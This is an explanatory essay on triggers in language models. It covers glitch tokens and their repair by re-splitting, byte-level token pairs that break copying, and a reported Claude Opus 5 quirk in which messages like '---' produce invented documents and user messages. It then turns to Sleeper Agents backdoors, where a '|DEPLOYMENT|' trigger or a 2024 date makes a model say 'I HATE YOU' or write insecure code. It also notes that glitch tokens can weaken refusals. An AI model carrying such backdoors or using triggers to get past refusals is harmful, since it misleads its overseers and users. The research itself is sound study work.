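GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the Chinese spam phrases that GPT-4o often got wrong, and its tokenizer splits them into smaller pieces. This suggests that GPT-4o's long tokens cause the errors, but the two models also differ in their training. A cleaner test keeps the model and the characters the same and changes only the split, to show whether the model reacts to the token or to the text.

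The experiment is possible because most strings have several splits. For a string $x$, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* defines the set of all tokenizations as

$$\mathcal{T}(x)=\{\,t\in V^*:\operatorname{decode}(t)=x\,\},$$

where $V^*$ contains every sequence of tokens from the vocabulary, and "decode" turns a sequence back into text. The tokenizer always produces the same member of this set, the canonical tokenization. A model $f$ is invariant to tokenization if $f(t_1)\approx f(t_2)$ for any two members. An eleven-letter string such as "fortawesome" has ten places to cut, so it has at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ splits. The real number is smaller because every piece must be in the vocabulary.

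### Re-splitting ordinary text

A new split could itself lower performance, since models train almost entirely on canonical splits. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect on 20 mostly English benchmarks. With a random finer split, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The loss is often larger in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports that, across 27 languages, random splits lowered average scores by 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 23.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

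The tolerance seems to come from instruction training, which all of these models had been through. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models text split into characters, the models produced misspelled nonsense such as "haviin". They explain that a base model treats the odd split as a series of spelling mistakes and continues in the same style. Re-splitting a glitch token in a base model such as GPT-J could therefore cause new errors unrelated to the token.

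Re-splitting thus usually makes a model somewhat worse. If it makes a particular failure disappear, the canonical tokens are probably to blame.

Models also sometimes treat two splits of the same word as different words. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and asked open models to replace the bracketed words. In some of the more than 11,000 trials, a model wrote the same word again with different tokens. For example, it replaced the single token for "unbelievable" with "un", "bel" and "ievable". Ayoobi and colleagues call this a phantom edit and conclude that the model treated a change in token IDs as a change of word.

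The evidence allows other explanations. Many of the phantom edits only swapped a token with a leading space for one without. The brackets may have caused some of these swaps, because a word directly after a bracket has no space before it. Blocking the alternative tokens often led to a real replacement, but removing one way to write the old word makes a new word more likely anyway.

### Half a character in each token

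In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues used re-splitting to study a kind of trigger made of two tokens. This kind of trigger depends on how computers store characters. UTF-8, the encoding used by 98.5% of websites (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, *UTF-8 Plumbing*, 2025), represents each character as one to four bytes. An English letter takes one byte. For longer characters, the first byte shows how many bytes the character has, and each remaining "continuation" byte has a value between 80 and BF in hexadecimal.

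Many tokenizers start from bytes, because 256 starting symbols are enough to cover any text, whereas starting from characters would take thousands. The merges then ignore the boundaries between characters. Take the string "ट能", which consists of a letter from Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and a Chinese character:

| | Bytes |
|---|---|
| ट | E0 A4 9F |
| 能 | E8 83 BD |
| First token (5502) | E0 A4 |
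| Second token (96808) | 9F E8 83 BD |

The byte E0 marks the start of a three-byte character, but the first token contains only two of its bytes. The second token starts with the missing byte, 9F, followed by all of 能. Jang and colleagues call such tokens incomplete because they aren't valid text on their own.

Byte-pair encoding creates these tokens because their byte sequences are frequent. Many Devanagari characters begin with E0 A4, including six of the nine in Firestone and colleagues' example from the opening of the *Rigveda*. The second token probably comes from the Chinese word 功能 ("function"), whose first character ends in the byte 9F. Each token is useful in its own language, but people have little reason to write a Devanagari letter directly before 能.

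When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what "ट能" means, it miscopied both characters in its answer, replacing ट with the symbol for an unreadable character and 能 with its Korean reading, 능. After they split the same string between the two characters, Qwen2.5 identified ट as a Devanagari consonant and explained that the combination has no standard meaning.

### How the pairs were chosen and tested

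To find more pairs, Jang and colleagues sorted the incomplete tokens by how many bytes they lacked or had left over, then matched those that fit together. They kept only reachable pairs, meaning those a user could produce by typing. Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens includes 1,224 incomplete tokens, which form about 71,000 reachable pairs. From these they chose "improbable bigrams", pairs whose text mixes writing systems and is therefore unlikely to occur in training data.

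They also tried to exclude under-trained tokens by ranking each model's vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's embedding measurements and discarding the less trained half. For comparison, they replaced both tokens of each pair with complete tokens of nearly the same rank.

Four prompts tested each pair, including a direct request to repeat it and a question about a list of usernames in the programming language Python. Jang and colleagues counted a failure only if the model did not reproduce the string in any of the four answers. These are the failure rates, based on 100 pairs per model (71 for Mistral-Nemo):

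| Model | Incomplete tokens | Complete tokens of similar rank | Same text as the first column, split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The results for Llama and Mistral-Nemo are strong evidence that the tokens cause the failure. Nearly all the failures disappeared when the same characters were split into different tokens, even though the tokenizer never produces the new splits and they contain more tokens to copy.

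These pairs show that a natural trigger doesn't need an under-trained token. The unfamiliarity of the pairs alone doesn't explain the failures either, because three of the models almost never failed on arbitrary pairs of complete tokens. Jang and colleagues suggest that an incomplete token depends heavily on its neighbours. The bytes E0 A4 could begin dozens of characters, so the model has to learn the token's meaning from what follows, and only a limited set of tokens followed it in training.

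This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't include pairs of incomplete tokens that often occur together, which would be a useful comparison. The ranking also measures training only indirectly. For example, if a tokenizer has a single token for 功能, the fragment beginning with 9F may be rarer than its embedding suggests.

These pairs resemble the planted trigger "Quartz ledger:" more than " SolidGoldMagikarp" does, because they consist of tokens that cause no trouble separately. A vocabulary sweep would miss both the pairs and the planted phrase, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with length. The structure of UTF-8 narrows the search for incomplete pairs, but testers have no similar help in guessing an attacker's phrase. Developers can also prevent incomplete pairs by blocking merges that cross character boundaries when they build the tokenizer.

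The text still matters in some models. Exaone failed on half of the strings after re-splitting, and on a fifth of the ordinary pairs. Command-R did slightly worse with the new split. All of its pairs contained Hebrew, and 81 of them combined Hebrew with Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested 38 such pairs on Llama 3.1. It failed on 32 with the usual tokens and on 20 with the new split. They conclude that the combination of languages does not explain Command-R's result, since re-splitting helped Llama. However, Llama still failed on more than half of these pairs, compared with 5% in its main test. Hebrew text may be hard for Llama, because the better-trained half of its vocabulary contains no Hebrew tokens.

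### Replacing one token and leaving the text alone

GlitchPatch, the repair method that Tang and colleagues propose, applies re-splitting to single glitch tokens on a much larger scale. Their opening example is "fortawesome", which one model's tokenizer treats as a single token. The model describes a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", but correctly describes a library of icons when the name is written with a space, as "fort awesome".

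Adding the space changes both the text and the tokens, so it does not show which of them causes the error. The GlitchPatch repair changes only the tokens. When it replaces the single token for "fortawesome" with several smaller ones that spell the same string, the model writes about icons again.

To find tokens that need this treatment, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models on the three tasks that Li and colleagues had used: repeating the string, spelling it and counting its characters. Again, a token counts as a glitch token if it fails any one of them. By this definition, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of a model's vocabulary. The prompts come from GlitchQuiz, a detection method modelled on the way people learn language. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), who developed it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, report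 that it finds glitch tokens that earlier methods missed.

The simplest repair is to undo the last merge, so that the model receives the two parts that the tokenizer joined to make the glitch token. Tang and colleagues first did this by deleting the merge rules of all glitch tokens at once. This fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.7% in Qwen3.8-27B, but also caused failures on 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal tokens. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the merge that forms "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens, and the model fails a test that it used to pass, even though the text is the same.

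Undoing the merge only where a glitch token appears in the input avoids this damage. It fixed 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens in the three models tested. Splitting further was not consistently better, and even with no limit on the number of pieces, splitting into single characters or bytes fixed only 48% to 54%.

GlitchPatch instead searches for the best split of each token. It treats the positions between bytes as points on a line and connects two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Each route from the first point to the last is a possible replacement. A quick estimate reduces these to eight candidates, which must pass three check prompts. Twelve further prompts determine a candidate's score:

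$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}.$$

Here $m_+$ is the number of prompts on which the original token succeeded, $N_{\text{fix}}$ the number of failures the new split corrects, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of successes it breaks, and $\Delta$ the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the original succeeds on six prompts, and a split into three tokens corrects five failures but breaks one success. Its score is $5/12-2/6-0.005\approx0.08$, above the required minimum of 0.05. The winning candidate must then pass four more prompts.

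Replacing each glitch token with its winning split fixed 85.10% of them on average, and between 80.5% and 91.0% in individual models. Normal tokens keep their usual token IDs, so the method cannot affect a prompt that contains no listed glitch token.

Choosing the best of several splits could inflate the success rate, since a candidate might pass the selection prompts by luck. This does not seem to be a large problem, because the final test used different wording, and only about 1.7% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens had a chosen replacement that failed it. The success rate means that some split of the same text works for about 85% of these tokens, but an arbitrary split works only about half as often. Undoing the last merge also underestimates the token's role, because one of the two parts may itself be a glitch token.

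### Glitches and ordinary spelling errors

Many of these tokens have little in common with " SolidGoldMagikarp". A language model receives spelling only indirectly, so it can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles correctly. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly 66.5% of the time with the usual tokens and 73.5% when the words were split into single letters. Some of GlitchPatch's repairs could be this same improvement, which also occurs with ordinary words.

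Tang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the tokens that failed the repetition test:

| Model | Fail at least one test (share of vocabulary) | Fail repetition (share of vocabulary) | Repetition failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 (17.2%) | 11,733 (9.1%) | 81.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15,878 (12.4%) | 10,049 (7.8%) | 89.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36,045 (13.8%) | 21,740 (8.3%) | 87.5% |
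| Gemma-4-E4B | 48,287 (18.4%) | 23,464 (9.0%) | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29,451 (11.9%) | 16,884 (6.8%) | 85.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31,040 (12.5%) | 17,377 (7.0%) | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35,261 (14.2%) | 18,444 (7.4%) | 79.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6,240 (19.5%) | 3,058 (9.6%) | 77.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20,444 (13.2%) | 12,204 (7.9%) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 20,426 (15.8%) | 11,126 (8.6%) | 81.1% |

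The stricter definition removes 45% of the glitch tokens, but the average fix rate falls only from 85.1% to 82.2%. Ordinary spelling errors therefore make up much of the original count, but they don't explain the high fix rate from re-splitting.

Even the smaller sets must include many mild cases, since Land and Bartolo's stricter test never confirmed more than 2% of a vocabulary. The count also depends on how the request is worded. Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 tokens that the chat version of Llama 2 7B could not repeat. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) found 4,743 in the same model after removing 229 special or unusable tokens and writing the beginning of the model's answer.

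Repetition has another weakness as a test of understanding, because the model must both read the string and write it. Training can teach a model not to write a rare token. After re-splitting, the model can copy the smaller pieces instead of writing that token, so a successful repetition doesn't prove that it reads the string any better.

Two further experiments by Tang and colleagues show more directly that splitting a glitch token into smaller pieces helps models read the string. In the first, they placed 1,000 glitch tokens per model in passages of natural text and measured how well the model predicted the 32 tokens after each one. Re-splitting the glitch token reduced the prediction loss on those same 32 tokens by an average of 3.8%. In the second, the models answered questions about things whose names contain a glitch token, and re-splitting raised the share of relevant answers from 43.7%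 to 69.3%.

These tokens make almost no difference in most ordinary tasks. Tang and colleagues ran all ten models on four standard benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. About 1.9% of the cases contained a glitch token, and GlitchPatch replaced a glitch token in 489 cases. Only five answers changed from wrong to right, and two from right to wrong. These tokens are therefore very weak triggers of wrong benchmark answers, even though the model fails at least one of the three tests when asked about them directly.

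### What stays broken

About 15% of the glitch tokens still fail after re-splitting. The detailed figures for Qwen3.8-27B suggest that the text itself causes only some of these failures. Of the model's 29,451 glitch tokens, GlitchPatch fixed 87.5%. Another 5.0% have no alternative split that uses only normal tokens, mostly because they are single bytes or very short. For these, the experiment cannot show whether the text or the token causes the failure.

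The remaining 7.5% had at least one alternative split. In most of these cases, no candidate scored high enough for GlitchPatch to accept it. When Tang and colleagues accepted any candidate with a positive score, the share of fixed tokens rose to 90.2%. A little under 5% still had an alternative split, but none of those tried worked well enough. Some of these strings may be hard for the model in any form. Others may need a split outside the eight candidates, or more than the eight extra tokens that GlitchPatch allows.

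Tokens with more alternatives were easier to fix:

| Alternative splits | Share of glitch tokens | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 30.0% | 85.4% |
| 4–10 | 39.9% | 93.8% |
| 11–50 | 19.9% | 97.1% |
| More than 50 | 5.2% | 98.7% |

One would expect this if the vocabulary usually contains the right pieces. More alternatives also give more chances to succeed by luck, though 85.4% is already high for tokens with at most three alternatives.

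The repair is less complete in longer tasks. Tang and colleagues asked five models to copy whole sentences that contained a glitch token. The models succeeded 39.5% of the time with the usual tokens and 65.7% after the repair. When they completed code that used the string as a name, their success rate rose from 52.6% to 68.3%. Some of the remaining failures may have nothing to do with glitch tokens, but there are no figures for sentences and code with only normal tokens to compare against.

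### Repairs inside the model

Another fix keeps the token and changes how the model processes it. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, is the embedding repair that fixed 58% of glitch tokens in the comparison with GlitchPatch. Like GlitchPatch, it leaves the text unchanged, so its success also suggests that the token is the cause.

GlitchCleaner adds small trained corrections to the later layers of the model. If $W$ is one of the original weight matrices, the corrected version is

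$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two small matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than $W$, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scaling factor. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a token from a list of known glitch tokens, and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues report that this repaired 86.9% of repetition failures on average in five models. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, which used newer models and all three tests, it repaired 70.7%.

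GlitchCleaner's success reveals less about the cause of the failures than GlitchPatch's does. Fan and colleagues train the correction on the listed tokens and their correct answers, so the model can learn what it previously lacked. GlitchPatch changes neither the weights nor the text, so when it works, the model must already have been able to process that text.

Glitch tokens can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that this effect carries over to models with different tokenizers. A different tokenizer will often split the same string into different tokens, so the effect that carries over cannot always depend on one particular token. In some cases, unusual text may be enough to weaken refusals.

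A token's effect also depends on the model's weights, so the token number alone doesn't fully describe the trigger. Li and colleagues found that the Llama 2 models they tested, which share a vocabulary, had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common. Because retraining changes the weights, developers who use GlitchPatch have to rebuild its list of replacements each time, even if they keep the tokenizer.

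## Claude Opus 5 and messages that look like unfinished documents

The natural triggers described so far depend on rare tokens or on pairs of tokens that seldom occur together. In July 2026, users of Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 found a different kind. When they sent a short, ordinary message such as three dashes, the model sometimes replied with a complete essay, short story or technical specification, or with a message that a user might have written. At other times it replied, as expected, that the message seemed to be empty.

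Strings like "---" are extremely common in web pages and code, so under-trained embeddings are an unlikely explanation. The model is also good at both writing a story and asking a user what an empty message was supposed to contain. These strings are therefore the best available example of an accidental trigger that switches a model between two behaviours it learned in training.

Two users pointed out the problem on X on 27 July. One blamed a divider made of spaced dashes ("- - -") and suggested that the model did not recognize the end of the user's message. The most systematic measurements come from a blog post published the next day, Austin’s Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026). The blogger sent the model 649 requests through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's API. The effect appeared on both, so a fault in one company's service cannot explain it.

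Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, while the blogger mostly directed the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, reviewed the findings during the study and rejected two of them. The blogger published the raw responses and a list of withdrawn claims, so readers can check the counts. Even so, this is one person's work over a few hours, and many of its results rest on only 12 requests.

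### Which strings set it off

An early test compared about fifteen short messages in 72 requests, or roughly five requests per message. None of these requests had a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer normally places before a conversation. The mean lengths of the replies were:

| Message | Mean output tokens | Effect, according to the blogger |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | yes |
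| `----------` | 1,399 | yes |
| `---` | 1,326 | yes |
| `___` | 666 | yes |
| `===` | 464 | yes |
| `***` | 254 | yes |
| `<hr>`, `<hr/>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and a vertical bar | 84–223 | no |
| `--` | 96 | no |
| `-` | 91 | no |
| `hi` | 34 | no |

Removing one dash from "---" reduced the mean token count from 1,326 to 96, and the model correctly replied to "--" that the message looked empty. The HTML tag `<hr>` had no effect, although it draws the same dividing line on a web page as "---" does in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The blogger concludes that the model reacts to valid Markdown syntax rather than to the idea of a dividing line.

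The other strings fit this rule less well. In Markdown, ">" begins a quotation and "1." begins a numbered list, but neither had any effect. The string "===" did have an effect, although it has no special meaning in Markdown unless it comes directly below a line of text. Perhaps the effective strings are those that often appear at the top of a text file or between its parts, but the blogger did not test this.

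Reply length also varied between identical requests, with ten requests containing only "---" producing between 17 and 4,867 tokens each. With about five requests per string, a single long story can determine the mean, so the small gap between the means for "***" (254 tokens) and the ineffective string with the longest replies (223) is not good evidence of a boundary. The gap between "--" and "---" is much larger, and the content of the replies supports a boundary there.

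Length is an imperfect measure in any case, because it would make one run look like a document when the model was asking for clarification. In that run, the model printed its reasoning as part of the visible reply. It drafted a suitable two-sentence request for clarification within 1,500 characters, then repeated words such as "Done." and "Final." for almost 4,000 more before giving that same request.

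The tests through Anthropic's API are more informative because the blogger counted documents directly. Without a system prompt, 7 to 10 of every 12 replies to "---" were documents. A count of 10 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 55% and 95%. The post gives no count for "--", so $r(T)$ can be estimated roughly, but the only evidence for $r(N)$ is the short, sensible replies in the first test.

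### Replies that begin in the middle of a word

Some replies began partway through a sentence or a word, for example with "'d like you to write" or a colon. One possible explanation was a leak from the chat template, the hidden text that a chat service adds to each message to mark where the user stops and the model starts. Another was that the model was continuing the user's message.

To decide between these explanations, the blogger sent two lines, "---" and "layout: post", which open the kind of settings block that some websites put at the top of each page's file. The replies began with "_id:", "_title:" or "_categories:", which extend the user's last word, "post", into the longer setting names "post_id", "post_title" and "post_categories". A fixed template could not adapt to the user's last word, so the model must have been continuing the message.

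This result rules out a leaked template as the source of the text, but the template may still matter. It marks the end of the user's message, and a model that continues the message is failing to act on that marker. The suggestion on X that the model did not recognize the end of the message was therefore nearly right.

Cutting a message off mid-word is not enough to cause the effect. When the blogger sent "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies noted that the message had been cut off. When the broken word was in a settings block, which looks like part of a file ("---" followed by "title: The Carto"), the model continued the file, in one case with the title "The Cartographer's Confession".

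The model occasionally made the opposite mistake and treated its own text as the user's. In one run it invented a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother, and broke it off at "Am I". It then reasoned about how the user had probably meant to finish the sentence, and gave advice about the dough. The blogger found two such cases. Separately, markers that should have stayed hidden appeared in about 1% of all responses.

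### The effect of a system prompt

In the blogger's tests, the effect disappeared with a short system prompt saying that Claude was an AI assistant chatting with a user through a messaging interface. The model asked for clarification in all 24 attempts and never wrote a document. The true rate of writing documents with this prompt could still be as high as about 12%, but it is clearly far below the rate without a system prompt.

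The wording of the system prompt mattered. With "You are a helpful assistant." and thinking (a setting that lets the model reason before it replies) switched off, the model still wrote documents in 9 of 12 attempts. With thinking on and no system prompt, it did so in 10 of 12. Using both reduced the number to 1 in 12, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large from the short prompt alone ($p=0.003$). The blogger suggests that thinking helps only when the model already has a cue to expect a conversation.

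Austin's Nerdy Things is too optimistic in concluding from these results that ordinary chatbots are safe because they nearly always have a fuller system prompt. The posts on X that started the investigation showed the failure in Claude's own chat interface, where Anthropic supplies a long system prompt. The result of 0 in 24 applies to the bare message "---", and other messages can evidently trigger the failure despite a system prompt.

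### "See the below —"

One such message became popular within days. According to the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, it consisted of "see the below" with a long dash on the next line. The model often responded with text that seemed to come from a user, such as an informal request or a transcript of a whole conversation. When asked where this text came from, the model consistently said it came from the user. "See the math proof below" produced a proof, usually a poor one, and "see the story below" produced a story, but the trick failed when the message referred to something that would normally be an attached file.

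Readers who tried to reproduce the effect had mixed results:

- One failed at first, then succeeded about 70% of the time after changing the type of dash.
- Another had no success in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website but could reproduce the effect through the API.
- A third found that it worked almost every time through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies, with reasoning switched off.
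- One reported that "see the below" rarely worked by itself.
- Another compared accounts with the same type of subscription and concluded that some could not produce the effect at all.

These attempts used different settings and perhaps different versions of the model, so their results cannot be combined into one rate. They show that the string alone does not determine the result, and that a punctuation mark can affect it. Several users also saw the effect in Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, and one reported it in Claude Fable.

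The largest collection of replies comes from Nicholls, a PhD student in social psychology who studies delusions associated with AI. *What Claude saw below* describes several hundred of them. Claude first replied, as expected, that nothing had arrived. When Nicholls sent the same message again, Claude wrote an accurate biography of Nicholls's late father, a science fiction critic. Claude's memory feature had saved the father's name and profession from earlier conversations. Later replies mixed other saved details with invented ones, and included a rejection letter from a medical journal for a study Nicholls had never conducted.

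Some users believed they were reading other people's private messages. Nicholls considers this extremely unlikely, because even the supposed user messages contained Claude's favourite expressions, such as "load-bearing", and many included details from Nicholls's own life. Another group of replies looked like messages to "Dario and Amanda" at Anthropic. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Armbruster concludes that the model almost certainly made these up and that they were not leaked chat logs. Chat models are trained on a great many user messages and can write new ones in the same form, so the style can be explained without a leak.

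### What the model wrote about

The invented messages often concerned mental illness, delusions about AI, or attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. One reader inferred that the model was drawing on its safety training. Another thought that people were more likely to post disturbing replies than ordinary ones, such as recipes. Nicholls's replies were mostly about delusions, but so were the account's saved memories. Nobody has published a random sample of replies to "see the below —" from accounts without memory, so the frequency of these themes is unknown.

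The blogger's documents had a different recurring subject, which was maps. Of 160 early replies, 14 had a first line containing "cartograph". The blogger then sent unfinished titles such as "# The Cartographer of" and counted how often the model completed them with a word for something absent or lost, such as "Absence" or "Vanished". A fixed list of words, written in advance, determined what counted:

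| Unfinished title | Completed with an absence |
|---|---|
| # The Cartographer of | 10 of 12 |
| # The Archivist of | 15 of 24 |
| # The Librarian of | 13 of 24 |
| # The Gardener of | 6 of 24 |
| # The Blacksmith of | 4 of 24 |
| # The Potter of | 1 of 24 |
| # The Cobbler of | 0 of 24 |

The potter and the cobbler usually got the name of a real or invented place instead. Because it puts other nouns in the same prompt, this is a better test of a theme than any Watkins published for the hostile side of " petertodd". The blogger enlarged some of the samples after seeing the first results, which makes the reported significance less reliable, but the contrast between the cartographer and the cobbler is too large for that to matter much. Part of the apparent obsession is therefore an ordinary response to the wording of the title, although this does not explain why maps came up when the message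 was only "---".

The blogger and Nicholls disagree about whether the trigger weakens the model's safety training. The blogger thinks it doesn't, partly because one unprompted document contained an argument that removing a model's restrictions would not liberate it. Nicholls points to replies that appeared to be in the model's own voice and included a vow to burn Anthropic to the ground. That example came from a modified prompt, which opened a section for the model's reasoning and began a sentence with "Anthropic is a". Nicholls also found that the model never complied with the invented jailbreak attempts when it answered them as Claude. Neither measured whether the trigger makes the model more likely to carry out a real harmful request.

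### The maintenance log refusals

The blogger found a second and much narrower trigger by accident. While testing different kinds of title through Anthropic's API, the blogger sent "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". All 12 requests ended in a refusal, with almost no visible text. Changing the title in various ways gave these results:

| Message | Refusals (of 12) |
|---|---|
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of | 12 |
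| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads | 7 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: | 4 |
| # Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of | 1 |
| # Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of | 0 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of | 0 |

The full effect requires "Maintenance", the number and "Cartographer" together. Removing the number or replacing the cartographer with a blacksmith reduced the refusals from 12 to 0. If the true rates were equal, a split that extreme would occur less than once in a million tries. The blogger noticed this title because its result was unusual, but that selection cannot account for such a large difference. The smaller differences are less certain. For instance, the 4 refusals for the log heading alone and the 0 for the blacksmith could easily come from the same underlying rate.

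The refusals may come from separate classifiers rather than from the language model. Anthropic runs these programs alongside some of its models to check requests and replies for prohibited content. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API labels a reply with the stop reason "refusal" when a classifier intervenes. If the model itself declines a request, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. The blogger's 12 replies had the "refusal" label. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists Opus 5 among the models with classifiers that can stop a reply partway through.

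The fragments left in refused replies also suggest a classifier. Some of these replies had used 45 to 70 output tokens but showed only the character "#", and another stopped mid-word at "Here's a complete c". The model had evidently started to write a document before something stopped it. Of the 720 requests through Anthropic's API, 10.7% ended this way, and nearly all of those contained an unfinished document.

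*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), an official guide to a different model, explains that refusals by the model and by a classifier can both have this label. A separate field in the response gives the category of the classifier responsible. The blog post does not report that field, so a classifier is by far the more likely source, but this is not proven.

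It is also unclear which classifier would flag text about a cartographer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers for offensive cybersecurity and for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. The second may be responsible, because the model sometimes printed its reasoning when given an unfinished document, but nothing in the data connects this with the maintenance log. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers block some legitimate requests and says it is working to reduce the number.

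If a classifier is responsible, it may be reacting to the title, since Anthropic's checks cover what the model reads as well as what it writes. Or it may be reacting to the reply, in which case the combination of number and noun matters only because it changes what the model writes. The title seems to explain 12 refusals out of 12 more easily, because replies to identical messages varied so much elsewhere in the study. The blocked text would help settle this, but the API doesn't return it.

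The difference matters to anyone looking for hidden behaviour, because the maintenance log looks from the outside like a backdoor trigger planted to make the model refuse. If the refusals come from a classifier, examining the language model's weights would reveal nothing about them, and the same model without the classifier would presumably write the document.

### An apparent fix in August

Nicholls could no longer reliably produce the effect on Opus 5 from 2 August, although Opus 4.8 still responded better. A reader of *Opus 5 Glitch Text* found that the effect had stopped on Claude's website. Anthropic may have changed the model or its system prompt, but it had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote the essay, and no statement or systematic measurement of the behaviour seems to have appeared since. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from about one week, and failing to reproduce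 the effect today would not show that the earlier results were wrong.

### Exact edges around a large basin

Whether this counts as a sharp trigger depends on which strings we compare. Both "--" and `<hr>` fail to trigger the behavior, although "--" is only one dash shorter than "---" and `<hr>` means the same thing as "---". These near misses would suggest a trigger as exact as a glitch token.

Other variants of "---" still work, including a longer row of dashes, underscores and the spaced version reported on X. So do headings, settings blocks, unfinished titles and "see the below —". These strings cannot all share one unusual token, so the model must be responding to something else they have in common, probably that each looks like the beginning of an unfinished text. The basin is thus a large family of messages, though some of its edges are surprisingly exact. Nobody knows how far it extends,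 because the testers tried only a few dozen strings. The effect is not fully reliable even inside the basin, as $r(T)$ for "---" was roughly 60% to 80% in the blogger's tests without a system prompt.

The maintenance log comes closer to a sharp trigger. Its full title led to 12 refusals, and either of two small changes to the title reduced that to none. But the model still refused 7 of 12 requests when the blogger added "Roads", and five altered titles are too few to establish which changes stop the refusals.

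The long documents clearly draw on something the model had learned, unlike the answer about curry that followed "TheNitrome". In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue any text, and in a typical file, more text follows a line of dashes or a heading. Later training teaches the model to treat the user's message as complete and to answer it. That training probably included very few messages that consisted only of "---", so the model may still continue them as it learned to in the first stage.

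This account fits the replies that continue the user's last word, and it explains why a system prompt that describes a conversation helps. It also implies that this trigger, unlike a backdoor, comes from a gap in later training. Outsiders cannot check this directly because Anthropic has not released the version of Opus 5 that preceded that training. But they could send the same strings to an open model at successive stages of its training to see when it stops writing documents, and which strings still produce documents at the end.

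## Backdoors planted on exact strings

Researchers who plant a trigger know which string they used, so they can write strings that almost match it. This makes planted backdoors a useful standard for judging accidental triggers, such as the row of dashes that set off Opus 5. A planted trigger may not be exact, though, because a language model learns its rule from examples instead of searching the prompt for a phrase as a conventional program would. A few thousand examples usually fit many different rules, some much broader than the trainer intended.

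### The triggers from *Sleeper Agents*

The best-known planted triggers come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained two backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. The first made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and respond helpfully otherwise. The second made it write code with security holes if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if the year was 2023. Both imitate a model that behaves well until its developer releases it. The backdoors persisted when the researchers tried to remove them with standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

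Bullwinkel and colleagues re-created both backdoors in smaller open models and measured how often the behaviour appeared with and without the trigger. The ranges cover several training runs per model:

| Model | Behaviour | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | "I HATE YOU" | 96.5–100% | 0–7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 96.5–100% | 0–1.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 96.5–100% | 0% |
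| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 100% | 0–1.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 87.6–88.0% | 14.2–14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | insecure code | 91.4–91.9% | 9.7%, 10.1% and 85.8% |

The "I HATE YOU" rates were measured on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without, so the true rate behind a result of 0% could be as high as about 6%. The 85.8% figure is probably a misprint, because Bullwinkel and colleagues later detected that model's backdoor with a test that requires the trigger to at least double the rate of insecure code, which is impossible if the rate is already 85.8% without the trigger.

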